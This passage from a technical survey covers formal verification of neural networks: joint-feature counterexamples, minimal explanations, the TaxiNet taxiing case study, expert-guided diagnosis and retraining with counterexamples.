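Testing each feature separately would have missed this failure. Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, define a network's sensitivity to a feature as the smallest change in that feature alone that changes the prediction, and they suggest measuring it separately for rises and falls. In the maintenance network, a rise of 0.45 in either vibration or temperature alone brings the score to 0, while no humidity reading between 0 and 1 does. When vibration and temperature rise together, a rise of 0.225 in each is enough. An engineer who took the single-feature figures as tolerances would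 therefore wrongly expect the network to tolerate a drift of 0.3 in every reading.

### The additive baseline

The last column of the table is the additive baseline, the margin expected if the features did not interact. Let D(U) be the largest drop in the margin when only the features in U may change. The interaction within U is D(U) minus the sum of the drops for its individual features. Changing vibration or temperature alone lowers the margin f by at most 0.10, so the baseline for the pair is 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05. Changing both can lower f to −0.15, a drop of 0.40, so the interaction is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20.

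The ReLU explains this figure. At the base input v + t − 1 is −0.2, so the first 0.2 of any rise has no effect on the score. When one reading rises by 0.3, only the last 0.1 affects the score. When both rise, the total is 0.6 and the first 0.2 is lost once instead of twice, so 0.4 affects the score. Humidity does not interact with these two readings. Changing it alone lowers the score by 0.03 and changing the pair lowers it by 0.40, which add up to exactly the 0.43 drop when all three change.

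Comparing breaking points would have hidden the interaction. The limit on ε is 0.45 when one reading changes and 0.225 when both do, but a linear model with equal weights would also show a ratio of two. It is more informative to compare 0.225 with 0.325, the ε at which the drops from changing each reading alone would add up to the whole margin. The size of the interaction also depends on ε, and below 0.1 there is none because the ReLU stays inactive even when both readings rise.

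Limits on the drops in f can prove that features interact, without computing exact minimums. Any counterexample gives a lower limit on the joint drop, and proofs over the single-feature sub-boxes give upper limits on the single drops. The early-exit counterexample (0.7, 0.6, 0.5) has f = −0.05, so the joint drop is at least 0.30. The verifier can prove that changing vibration alone or temperature alone never pushes f below 0.15, so each single drop is at most 0.10 and their sum is at most 0.20. The joint drop therefore exceeds the sum of the single drops by at least 0.10, and this excess must come from interaction.

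The joint drop can also be smaller than the sum of the individual drops. This happens when changing either feature alone is enough to produce the effect, so changing the second adds little.

Analysts should measure the drops in the network's raw scores, because converting scores to probabilities can make additive effects look like interactions. Suppose each of two changes lowers a raw score of 4 by 2, and both together lower it by 4. After logistic conversion, the probability starts at 0.98 and falls to 0.88 after one change and 0.50 after both, so the single drops add up to about 0.20 while the joint drop is 0.48. For a classifier with many classes, it is also best to compare the drops for one wrong class at a time. The wrong class that determines the overall margin can change with the input, and this alone can make the joint drop differ from the sum of the single drops.

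### Contrastive and abductive explanations

Research on formal explanations uses other names for the same sets. A contrastive explanation is a set of features that can change the outcome if they vary while the rest stay fixed, so a minimal contrastive explanation is a minimal change set. An abductive explanation, also called a sufficient explanation, is a set of features that guarantees the outcome if they stay fixed, whatever values the others take within the box. It is minimal if letting any one of its features vary as well would break the guarantee.

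For the maintenance network at ε = 0.3, fixing either vibration or temperature alone guarantees the property, so any failure requires both to change. Each reading by itself is a minimal abductive explanation, and there are no others. At ε = 0.5, changing either reading alone can break the property. There are then two minimal change sets with one feature each, and the only minimal abductive explanation contains both readings.

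The minimal abductive explanations and the minimal change sets determine each other through hitting-set duality. Fixing the features in a set S guarantees the property exactly when changing the remaining features cannot break it. This means that every minimal change set contains at least one feature from S, in which case S is said to hit them all. The minimal abductive explanations are the sets that hit every minimal change set but would miss at least one if any feature were removed. The same argument works in the other direction, so an analyst who has all the sets of one kind can compute the other kind without running the verifier again.

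An engineer deciding what to do about a joint failure can use the change set to see which features can cause it by changing together, and the abductive sets to see which readings would have to be accurate to prevent it. At ε = 0.3, the engineer could rule out the violation by improving either the vibration sensor or the temperature sensor so that its reading no longer drifts.

### The cost of searching subsets

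With n features there are 2ⁿ subsets, which is 8 for the maintenance network and over a million for 20 features. There could also be 184,756 minimal change sets with 20 features, if every set of ten breaks the property and no set of nine does. Searching only single features and pairs takes at most 210 queries for 20 features. This finds every change set of one or two features but misses failures that need three or more.

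Finding one minimal set takes far less work. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes the standard procedure for abductive explanations, which starts with all features fixed and frees them one at a time. If the verifier still proves the property, the feature stays free; otherwise the procedure fixes it again. One pass, with one query per feature, gives a minimal set. To find a minimal change set, the analyst starts with all features free, fixes them one at a time, and keeps a feature fixed if the verifier still finds a counterexample. If a query times out, the analyst has to leave that feature free, so the final set may be larger than necessary.

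The queries are similar, so a verifier can reuse work from one query in others. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) arranges them in a search tree, where they differ only in which features are fixed. A combination of ReLU states that is impossible in one sub-box is also impossible in every sub-box inside it, so the verifier doesn't need to rule it out again.

A minimal set of features may not be the smallest one. In an example from Boumazouza and colleagues, an explanation has two features, neither of which is enough alone, although a different single feature would have been sufficient. For abductive explanations in general networks, finding the smallest set is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, a level of difficulty above verification. In the worst case it takes exponentially many queries, each of which is NP-hard. Even a minimal set can be hard to find. *Unifying Formal Explanations*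 (2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds minimal contrastive sets for neural networks in a probabilistic version of the problem that uses a data sample.

An analyst who only wants to know how many features a failure needs can limit the number that may change instead of naming them. Boumazouza and colleagues use an input set in which each feature may change by up to ε but at most m features may change at once. A verifier that can handle this restriction would return UNSAT for the maintenance network at m = 1 and SAT at m = 2, which would show that the failure needs two features to change. Boumazouza and colleagues use the restriction to tighten their bounds rather than to count features.

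### Releasing many features at once

Boumazouza and colleagues developed FAME to avoid testing features one by one. It computes a linear bound on how far any wrong class can overtake the right one. In a linear bound, each feature contributes separately to the worst case, so FAME can add up the worst-case contributions of a whole group. If the sum is no larger than the margin that the bound guarantees at the base input, the whole group can vary safely. FAME adds up separate contributions as the additive baseline does, but its result is a proof because the bound holds for every input in the box and so already allows for interactions.

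Linear bounds are conservative, so they can miss features that could safely vary. For the maintenance network, the usual linear bound over the full box guarantees a margin of only 0.05 at the base input, where the true score is 0.25. Vibration and temperature contribute 0.10 each and humidity contributes 0.03, so the bound allows only humidity to vary. Fixing vibration narrows the range of the ReLU's input and tightens the bound. The guaranteed margin rises to 0.20, and temperature and humidity together contribute 0.08, so both can vary. FAME therefore recomputes the bounds on smaller input sets after each round.

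The experiments compared FAME with VeriX+, a leading tool for abductive explanations that relies on the verifier Marabou. They used handwritten digits (MNIST) with ε = 0.05 and traffic signs (GTSRB) with ε = 0.01, and averaged over those of 100 images for which the network was not robust. In the combined version, FAME releases as many features as it can and VeriX+ then finishes the search:

| Network | VeriX+ alone: features | Time | FAME with VeriX+: features | Time |
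|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 s | 224 | 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 s | 114 | 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 s | 333 | 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 s | 322 | 138.1 s |

FAME's explanations were about 6 per cent larger on the fully connected traffic-sign network, although Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME consistently gives smaller ones. The speed-up was also greatest on that network, at about six times.

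The duality implies that every change set must include at least one pixel from a 224-pixel explanation, and that each of the 224 pixels belongs to at least one minimal change set. The change sets could be small or large, so the size of the explanation does not show how many pixels must change to cause a failure. An analyst who wants to explain a joint failure has to search for the change sets directly.

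Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, look for large sets of influential features that are still safe to change. The user specifies a dangerous mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h sign. Their tool, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect that mistake. It then uses a binary search to find the largest set of top-ranked pixels that can be changed together by up to ε and are proven not to cause the mistake. In a small example with 16 features, the proof fails for the top 16, 8 and 6 but succeeds for the top 4 and 5, so the guarantee covers the five most sensitive features but not the top six.

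The binary search is valid because the sub-boxes are nested, and it needs about log₂(n) proofs. On digits, letters, traffic signs and a network that steers aircraft on taxiways, Wang and colleagues report explanations with over 30 per cent higher fidelity than those from existing methods. But the guarantee is only that the right class outscores the named one, so the network could still switch to a third class. The top six features also may not be a minimal change set, because the sixth may need only one of the others to cause the mistake. A failed proof may result from loose bounds rather than a real counterexample.

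### Models with explicit interactions

In most networks the interactions are hidden in the weights. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which they are visible. A neural additive model computes its score as a constant plus the outputs of several small networks, each of which receives one feature. The additive baseline is exact for such a model, and earlier work showed that finding its smallest abductive explanation takes only a linear number of verification queries. Refaeli and colleagues added small networks that receive two or more features and proved that finding the smallest explanation is then as hard as for general networks, even if each small network receives at most a fixed number of features.

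They offer two ways around this. One is to calculate the worst drop for each small network separately and add them up. If the total is no larger than the original margin, the explanation is certainly sufficient. But the test can be too strict, because a feature that enters two small networks may take a different value in each calculation. In their example, a feature x₂ can be 0 or 1. One small network outputs −2 and 3 for these values, and the other outputs 3 and −2, so the true total is always 1. The separate minimums add up to −4, so the test rejects an explanation that is sufficient.

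The other way is to merge all small networks that share features into one group. Then no feature belongs to two groups, so the drops of the groups do add up, and the result is the smallest explanation for the original model. This works only if the groups stay small.

The experiments used nine tabular datasets with ε = 0.1 and models that allow interactions between pairs. The comparison was with the one-at-a-time procedure, which processed the features either in a standard order or by sensitivity. These are the average shares of features in the explanation when the groups were small:

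| Dataset | Merged groups | One at a time, standard order | One at a time, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census data) | 19.5% | 25.7% | 23.7% |
| Breast Cancer | 1.6% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 19.7% | 31.5% | 23.7% |
| German Credit | 31.3% | 66.3% | 54.8% |
| HELOC (home loans) | 21.1% | 55.2% | 62.3% |

The merged method gave the smallest average on all nine datasets, while the stricter test with separate drops did so on only four. Some of the largest differences may not come from the search strategy alone. On German Credit and HELOC, the one-at-a-time procedure in standard order averaged about 50 minutes per explanation, and several averages elsewhere in the results are almost exactly an hour. This suggests that many runs reached a time limit and stopped before their explanation was minimal.

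On COMPAS, the two search orders produce sets of different average size, even though both are meant to end with a set from which nothing more can be removed. A single minimal set is therefore one of several possible answers, and an analyst should repeat the search in different orders before telling an expert that certain features are the ones that matter.

Letting more features interact at once improved the models but made them harder to explain. On the Bike Sharing data, accuracy rose from 0.916 with interactions between pairs of features to 0.930 with interactions between four. The method solved every case with pairs and triples but had much more difficulty with four.

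### Single-sensor and multi-sensor noise

Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, compared noise in one sensor feature with noise in all of them. Their main example network estimates the charge of a lithium-ion battery from five inputs: voltage, current, temperature, average voltage and average current. Each query covered 30 time steps, and the estimate had to stay within 5 per cent of the true charge. They repeated this for 100 consecutive points in the test data.

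The verifier proved the property at all 100 points when one randomly chosen feature had noise, even when the noise reached 10 per cent of the feature's mean. When all five features had noise, it proved the property at all 100 points with 1 per cent noise and at none with 2.5 per cent. Pal and colleagues attribute the difference to the cumulative effect of noise in several features.

That explanation is reasonable, but the results do not show an interaction. If the network were linear and all five features contributed equally, a joint limit of 2.2 per cent would imply a limit five times as high, or 11 per cent, for a single feature, which fits both observations. The chosen feature may also have had an unusually weak effect, since nobody tested the other four separately. The method also over-approximates the network's output, so failing to find a proof at 2.5 per cent does not mean that a counterexample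 exists. Testing for an interaction would require finding the output range for each of the five features at the same noise level and comparing the sum of those ranges with the joint range.

The study also shows that the number of changed values can be a poor guide to the effect on robustness. Adding noise to all five features gave the same robustness results whether it covered all 30 steps (150 values) or only the last step (five values). For a second network, which predicts the remaining life of a turbofan engine from 17 features, noise in one feature at every step reduced robustness more than noise in all features at the last step. At the highest noise level, the verifier proved 8 of 100 points robust with noise in one feature and 13 with noise in the last step. This is weak evidence, because the network predicted poorly to begin with and was never proved robust at more than 13 points.

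The annual verification competition has a related benchmark from Collins Aerospace, also about the remaining life of aircraft components. According to Ladner and colleagues, its robustness queries each vary 2 to 16 inputs by 5 to 40 per cent. The competition compares verifiers rather than networks, so its results don't show how the failure rate depends on the number of inputs varied. Someone could test this on the same networks by keeping the base inputs and the noise level fixed and adding the varying inputs one at a time.

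### Correlated features and impossible combinations

All these tests assume that one feature can change while the others stay fixed, which is often untrue of real features. In the battery network, a disturbance that shifts the voltage for some time also shifts the average voltage, so a test that varies only one of them represents a state that cannot last.

*Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2022) discusses the same problem for images. A box that contains every brightened version of a photograph also contains images in which only some pixels became brighter, and a verifier may return one of those as a counterexample. The remedy is to add a first layer that encodes the dependency between pixels, like the one in veriFIRE.

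Suppose a heavier load raises the vibration and temperature of the maintenance machine by the same amount s. Setting v = 0.4 + s and t = 0.4 + s replaces the two readings with one network input, the load. With humidity unchanged, the resulting network breaks the property once s exceeds 0.225. The minimal change set now has one member, the load, although two readings change. This description is better for an engineer because the failure no longer looks like a coincidence of two separate events.

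A dependency between features can also rule out the failure. If a controller slows the machine whenever it gets hot, v + t might never exceed 1.1. With that constraint, the lowest score in the box is 0.12 and the verifier returns UNSAT.

Constraints make the additive baseline harder to interpret. If temperature always stays within 0.1 of vibration, either feature can rise by only 0.1 on its own, which does not change f. Both single drops are then 0, and the apparent interaction doubles from 0.20 to 0.40 although the network is the same. The analyst should therefore leave the constraint out of the baseline when studying how the network combines its inputs, but include it in the search for minimal change sets when studying which failures can happen.

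Tabular datasets often store a category such as occupation as several columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. Changing the occupation always changes two columns, so the analyst should treat the whole group as one feature. For features with a limited number of values, Refaeli and colleagues check each possible value, which avoids impossible mixtures such as half of one occupation and half of another.

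Correlation also affects how often a joint failure occurs. If the maintenance machine's readings drift with a standard deviation of 0.1, as before, a correlation of 0.9 between vibration and temperature raises the probability of a violation from below 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent. With a correlation of −0.9, the probability is practically zero.

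## Tracing failures to their cause with domain experts

A minimal change set shows which readings must change to break the property, but not why the network responds to them that way. Suppose an expert confirms that the maintenance network shouldn't call for an inspection when vibration and temperature rise together. The training data may have contained no healthy machines with both readings high, or somebody may have copied the labels from an old alarm rule. Both explanations fit the counterexamples equally well, so the engineer needs further evidence to choose between them.

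To get that evidence, the analyst describes the failures in terms an expert uses, and together they form a hypothesis about the cause. The analyst then reruns the failing cases with only the suspected cause changed to find out which component produced the error. Refaeli and colleagues mention such a root-cause analysis for the veriFIRE wildfire detector, but the most detailed published example is for an aircraft taxiing system.

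### Describing failures in the expert's terms

*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the software verifier ESBMC, reports that developers find interpreting counterexamples harder than dealing with installation, speed or licensing. The verifier's counterexamples can be hundreds of steps long. A neural network counterexample made of pixels is no easier to read.

One remedy is to translate the solver's output into the language of the application. *Why does it fail?* (Eriksson, 2026) does this for railway signalling software, where a raw counterexample can assign true or false to millions of variables. The method combines the states of individual lamps into the signal they display. It then uses definitions of railway terms to explain the failure one level at a time, for example from "this route is unsafe" to "a train is standing on it". A railway expert has to write these definitions and rank the terms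 by importance. The method uses the ranking to decide what to leave out.

The number of examples shown to an expert also matters. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) describes interviews with three practitioners about heart recordings altered to change a classifier's diagnosis. All three preferred to see a single altered recording with the change highlighted. Three interviews are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest showing an expert one clear case of each pattern before the whole collection.

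Analysts also can't expect experts to do the technical analysis themselves. In a survey of 19 clinicians reported in *Differences in technical and clinical perspectives on AI validation in cancer imaging*, 80 per cent said they did not know how to analyse a model's errors. The analyst therefore has to find the patterns in the errors and ask the expert about the application.

### TaxiNet: counterexamples from a flight simulator

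TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A neural network takes images from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading angle. A handwritten controller turns these estimates into a steering command. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) follows TaxiNet from its first failures through diagnosis to retraining.

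The counterexamples in the TaxiNet study come from simulation alone, without proofs. Each is a run of the flight simulator X-Plane that breaks a requirement written in temporal logic, a notation for how a system must behave over time. *ScenicProver* (2025) describes a later tool that combines such simulation tests with proofs.

Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline at all times. Fremont and colleagues also wanted to test starting positions up to 8 metres away, so for those runs they only required the aircraft to come within 1.5 metres in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. Each run also received a margin, known in temporal logic as robustness.

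The tests used Scenic, a programming language for describing which scenes can occur and how often, and VerifAI, a toolkit that picks scenes, runs the simulator and stores the conditions and margin of every run in a table. The scenes varied in six values that a pilot would understand without explanation: the aircraft's position (two coordinates), its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day.

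In over 4,000 runs, TaxiNet met the requirement 55.2 per cent of the time, and in 9.1 per cent of runs the aircraft left the runway entirely. The runs were chosen at random, so these figures are fair estimates of the failure rates in this scenario. They don't apply to ordinary taxiing, because about four runs in five start more than 1.5 metres from the centreline, and some start at an angle of up to 30 degrees.

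### Three patterns and an airport map

Fremont and colleagues plotted the margin against each condition. VerifAI also offers clustering and principal component analysis, but with only six values they could see the patterns directly:

- **Time of day.** TaxiNet consistently failed in the early morning, while almost all runs in the late morning succeeded.
- **Clouds.** At 8 am it did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky. At 2 pm it did much worse under a clear sky.
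- **Position.** It performed similarly along the whole runway, except when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres from the beginning. There the aircraft veered off the runway.

The airport map explained the last pattern. Another runway crosses the test runway at about 1,450 metres, and the simulator's pictures showed that the centreline and edge markings are obscured there. VerifAI's table recorded the distance along the runway but not what was there, so analysing the table alone could not have revealed the crossing.

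Fremont and colleagues attributed the early-morning failures to dim light. This is plausible, as is the explanation for the intersection, but they did not test either separately. They could have brightened the morning pictures without moving the sun, or painted the markings across the intersection. The second test would show whether the failure comes from the missing markings or from the lines of the other runway.

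A plausible cause of failure can also turn out to be harmless. The first version of the scenario included a tyre mark on the runway, but the mark had a negligible effect on TaxiNet and the team removed it.

### Switching off the shadows

The cloud pattern was harder to explain. TaxiNet performed badly between 2 and 3 pm under a clear sky, even though the pictures are bright and the runway is easy to see. Brightness could not be the problem, because TaxiNet did very well at noon. Fremont and colleagues compared pictures from different times and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter, which would explain why TaxiNet did better on cloudy afternoons.

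To test this, they fixed the aircraft's starting position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, running the experiment once as usual and once with X-Plane's shadows switched off. Performance fluctuated strongly throughout the afternoon with shadows on, but the fluctuations disappeared when they were off. This is much better evidence than the original pattern, because switching off the shadows leaves the light unchanged, whereas the time of day changes both.

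Removing a suspected cause shows whether the failure needs it under the tested conditions, but not whether that cause is enough to produce the failure. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) explains why neither answer follows from the other. In its example, a simulated car with a neural controller crashes on a track with several obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, but so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone therefore doesn't prevent the crash, and an analyst who tried only that would wrongly conclude that it plays no part. Removing obstacles 1 and 3 together does prevent the crash, although those two alone can't reproduce it.

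The maintenance network behaves similarly. Resetting vibration removes the violation at (0.7, 0.7, 0.8), but raising vibration alone doesn't produce one. The equivalent test for TaxiNet would add an afternoon shadow to a noon picture and check whether the estimates get worse. Fremont and colleagues report only the test without shadows.

These tests require many simulation runs when there are many possible causes. With 15 to 19 obstacles, Yaacov and colleagues searched for a set whose removal prevents the crash. Their method first estimates how much each obstacle matters. It needed between 5 and 78 per cent fewer runs than trying every combination in order of size, but still took about 2,300 in the hardest setting. An expert who can narrow the list to two or three plausible causes makes most of those runs unnecessary.

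### Locating the faulty component

TaxiNet could fail because the network misjudged the aircraft's position or because the controller steered badly. To find out which, Fremont and colleagues reran the counterexamples with the aircraft's true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The system then met the requirement every time, so they concluded that the network's errors had caused all the failures.

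The test rules out a controller that fails even with perfect information. A better controller might still have coped with the same estimates, for example by ignoring a sudden, brief jump. One could check this by keeping the network and replacing the controller.

Substitution also can't show which component should change. Suppose the maintenance machine is really at (0.4, 0.4, 0.5) but its sensors have drifted and report (0.7, 0.7, 0.8). Giving the network the true readings raises f from −0.18 to 0.25, which suggests that the sensors are at fault, but the property requires the network to tolerate exactly this much drift. The engineer can recalibrate the sensors or change the network, and the choice depends on cost and on what the sensor manufacturer has promised.

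In larger systems, several components may contribute to one failure. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites a study of 221 bugs in robotics software, which found that failures often involve several communicating components even when the fix is in a single file. The paper also describes ROCAS, a tool that narrows down causes by rerunning a driving scenario while varying software and physical parameters. Like the TaxiNet tests, ROCAS needs a scenario that engineers can replay. If they have only a recording of an incident, they can look for likely causes but can't remove one and check whether the failure still occurs.

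### Retraining TaxiNet

Fremont and colleagues then trained new versions of the network on pictures from the Scenic scenario. They used the same number of pictures and the same training settings as for the original network, so any improvement had to come from the content of the pictures.

| Version | New training pictures | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 55.2% | 9.1% |
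| Random | Random samples from the scenario | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread | Samples spaced evenly over the scenario | 83% | 0.6% |
| Targeted | More from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Even spacing avoids the gaps and clusters that random sampling leaves by chance. If each version had about 4,000 runs, the difference between 82 and 83 per cent could be chance, but the fall from 3.9 to 0.6 per cent is too large for that. Some of that fall could still be luck in training, since the results cover only one network of each kind. The test runs came from the same scenario as the new pictures, so the figures measure how well the network adapted to this runway and these conditions.

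The evenly spread version performed consistently throughout the day and under each type of cloud, which suggests that the original training pictures had too little variety in lighting. It still failed at the runway intersection.

For the targeted version, the team raised the share of pictures from the stretch around the intersection (1,200 to 1,600 metres) from 20 to 50 per cent, and the share from the first 400 metres from 20 to 35 per cent, because the network had difficulty there too. The remaining 15 per cent came from the other 1,200 metres. The aircraft now rarely left the runway at the intersection, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. On the rest of the runway, the targeted version did worse than both the random and the evenly spread versions. Fremont and colleagues suggest that further improvement may need a larger training set.

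They also tried adding pictures instead of replacing them. Starting from the random version, which had met the requirement in 82 per cent of runs, they increased the data by 20 per cent and continued training:

| Added pictures | Met the requirement |
|---|---|
| More random samples from the scenario | 85% |
| Samples concentrated on known failures | 82% |
| Runway intersection only | 73% |

For the middle row, VerifAI had used about 1,200 runs to learn where the random version failed. About 79 per cent of the resulting samples came from between 1,400 and 1,600 metres. This agrees well with the diagnosis, but adding the pictures did not improve the network, and those from the intersection alone made it considerably worse. Finding the condition that causes a failure therefore does not always show how to correct it. If the markings are missing from the picture, the network may have too little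 information to locate the centreline, however many such pictures it trains on.

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) reports more success with added failures. Adding morning and night failures from one runway to TaxiNet's original training data made taxiing safer and more accurate. On a runway at Atlanta, the retrained network still failed where another runway merges from the right, which the added pictures did not cover. Even the best version from 2020 failed in 14 per cent of runs. Fremont and colleagues call this clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though they note that TaxiNet was a prototype not meant for deployment.

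### What the experts supplied

Boeing's engineers supplied the network and the limit of 1.5 metres, but at first deliberately withheld details of the training pictures. The Berkeley researchers who ran the tests therefore couldn't simply look for failures in conditions they knew were missing from the data. After they drew their first conclusions, Boeing told them how it had trained the network. They then trained their own copy and repeated every experiment, with similar results. The published figures come from this second round.

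VerifAI ran the simulations and recorded the results, but people chose which conditions to vary. Without the time of day in the table, the early-morning failures would have looked random. People also consulted the map, noticed the shadow and thought of switching it off. An automatic search can miss something like the shadow, which was not one of the six conditions and appeared only in the pictures.

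Most of this required careful observation and some knowledge of airports rather than years of flying experience. The study doesn't describe a panel of pilots or airport staff, so it supports controlled testing more strongly than consulting experts.

### Experts in recent studies

Studies from 2025 and 2026 involve experts more formally, particularly in medicine, but none of those below showed a group of experts a verifier's counterexamples for a neural network and then changed the network.

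In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) surveyed five clinicians about models that predict whether a prostate cancer patient will survive ten years after treatment. They asked how an increase in each feature would affect survival if everything else stayed the same. From the answers and a discussion with their main clinical collaborator, they identified nine features, including tumour stage, for which a higher value should never improve predicted survival.

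Both a neural network and a model made of decision trees broke this rule for cancer stage. Vallon and colleagues built the nine rules into the tree model, which removed the erratic behaviour. Its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks survivors above non-survivors, stayed at 0.77. They found the violations in plots that average over all patients, so they could have missed violations for individual patients. A verifier could check the rule for each patient separately.

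They then asked six clinicians to compare explanations from the original and the corrected model for 216 patients, 36 per clinician, without telling them how the models differed. The clinicians' choices distinguished the models more clearly when the two explanations differed more. A reviewer who sees one patient at a time may therefore miss a fault that is easy to state as a general rule, which is a good reason to ask experts for rules before showing them individual cases.

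In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) took their rules from clinical guidelines instead of a panel. Their model, also made of decision trees, predicted whether bladder cancer would return in 435 trial patients. They made one feature worse at a time and checked whether the predicted risk fell. It fell in 74.3 per cent of tests for tumour stage and 90.2 per cent for carcinoma in situ, a flat but aggressive form of the disease.

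The patients' records showed the same reversal. The cancer returned in 45.1 per cent of patients at the least advanced stage but in only 28.4 per cent at the next. Somebody who knows how hospitals work can suggest that doctors treat more advanced cancers more aggressively, which prevents some recurrences. Abbas and colleagues ruled out the possibility that they had caused the reversal by excluding patients with short follow-up, because it also appeared in the full group of 472. But they couldn't fully separate the effect of treatment from that of severity. Patient records have no equivalent of the shadow switch, so the treatment explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

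It also can't explain every violation. A larger number of tumours lowered the predicted risk in 19.7 per cent of tests, although in the data more tumours went with more recurrences. Building the guideline rules into training removed all the violations, and the AUC changed only from 0.718 to 0.723. The corrected model made almost no use of tumour stage, which ranked 17th of 18 features in importance, so it had stopped using the misleading pattern without learning how stage affects recurrence.

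A test with pathologists resembles the shadow experiment more closely. In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026) generated altered tissue images that shift a neural classifier towards a different answer. Three pathologists and one trainee reviewed 30 such changes between healthy and cancerous colon tissue. When the answer shifted towards healthy tissue, they saw abnormal cell nuclei disappear and normal mucus-producing cells appear, so the classifier was responding to medically sensible features.

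A classifier might also respond to the colour of the laboratory stain. To check this for a classifier that predicts a genetic marker of colorectal cancer, the team made hybrid images that combined the tissue of one image with the stain of another. Most of the change in the prediction came from the tissue. The method separates stain from tissue only approximately, and the team aimed to audit the classifiers rather than change them.

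*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes how expert assessors judged two agents in three 30-minute runs each. After their feedback, the developers changed one agent, Hawk, to identify conflicts between aircraft earlier and move the aircraft into better positions in advance. They could turn a comment directly into a new rule because Hawk follows written rules, whereas a neural network has no such rules to edit.

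In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) used a solver to find counterexamples in models that predict where an earthquake will push the ground sideways. Each counterexample is a site with a groundwater depth, a slope, a strength of shaking and a distance to the nearest free face, such as a riverbank, so an engineer can judge it immediately. One rule forbids predicting movement more than 2.5 kilometres from a free face when the shaking is weak. Only 4 of the 7,291 sites in the data meet those conditions, so the models had almost no examples from which to learn the rule. Kumar used the counterexamples to decide which constraints to add. For one type of tree model, a fully constrained version met three of the four rules instead of none, but its accuracy fell from 80.1 to 67.2 per cent.

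In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues applied a verifier to another Boeing network, which warns a landing aircraft of a collision with a vehicle on the ground. They took 50 situations that had ended in a collision in the simulator and changed one of the network's eight inputs at a time. The verifier found three situations in which a change in the vehicle's speed could cancel the warning, and one for each of the other inputs. These numbers are too small to show that speed matters most, and the comparison also depends on how the inputs are scaled.

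Kouvaros and colleagues suggest that a slower vehicle may never reach the aircraft's path. If so, the network correctly cancels the warning, and the property should not require one. For each counterexample, rerunning the situation in Boeing's simulator at the changed speed could show whether the collision still happens.

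## Changing the training data

Once an expert has confirmed a fault and the team has a likely cause, the team usually starts by retraining the network on different data. It can add the counterexamples themselves, add new samples from the conditions in which the network failed, or change the balance of the existing data. It can also add a penalty for breaking the property to the training loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. None of these methods guarantees that the new network meets the property, so the team has to run the verifier again.

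### Labelling a counterexample

A verifier returns an input for which the network's output is wrong, but ordinary training also needs the correct output, which the property often doesn't specify. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, give an example from ACAS Xu, the aircraft-advisory networks. When another aircraft is dangerously close, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Any of the four turn advisories would satisfy this, but a label has to be one of them. For the maintenance network, any score of at least 0 is acceptable at (0.7, 0.7, 0.8). Copying the label 0.25 from the base input would demand a much higher score than the property requires, and the new network might then fail to flag machines just outside the box that need an inspection.

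The easiest way to label an image counterexample is to give it the label of its base image. That label is wrong when the perturbation has made the image look like something else, as Afzal and colleagues found for about one in nine counterexamples on a small MNIST network. It is better to leave such images out of the training data.

A simulator can label the pictures it generates, because its settings determine what each one shows. Most of the successful experiments below rely on this. Without a simulator, somebody has to label each input by hand, which limits how many a team can add.

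### Adding the counterexamples themselves

*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) set the pattern for this approach, using squeezeDet, a network that draws boxes around cars in pictures of roads. An image generator placed one to three cars on a road background and adjusted brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. It chose each picture by sampling, without a verifier. A picture counted as a counterexample if precision (the share of predicted boxes that match a real car) or recall (the share of real cars the network found) was below 75 per cent.

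The first network trained on 1,500 random pictures and reached 98 per cent precision and recall on 750 others. The team then collected 1,500 counterexamples with each of four sampling methods, added half of them to the training set and kept the other half for testing. These are the results on a test set that mixes counterexamples from all four methods:

| Added to the training set | Precision | Recall |
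|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of existing pictures | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| Counterexamples, random | 77.0% | 88.2% |
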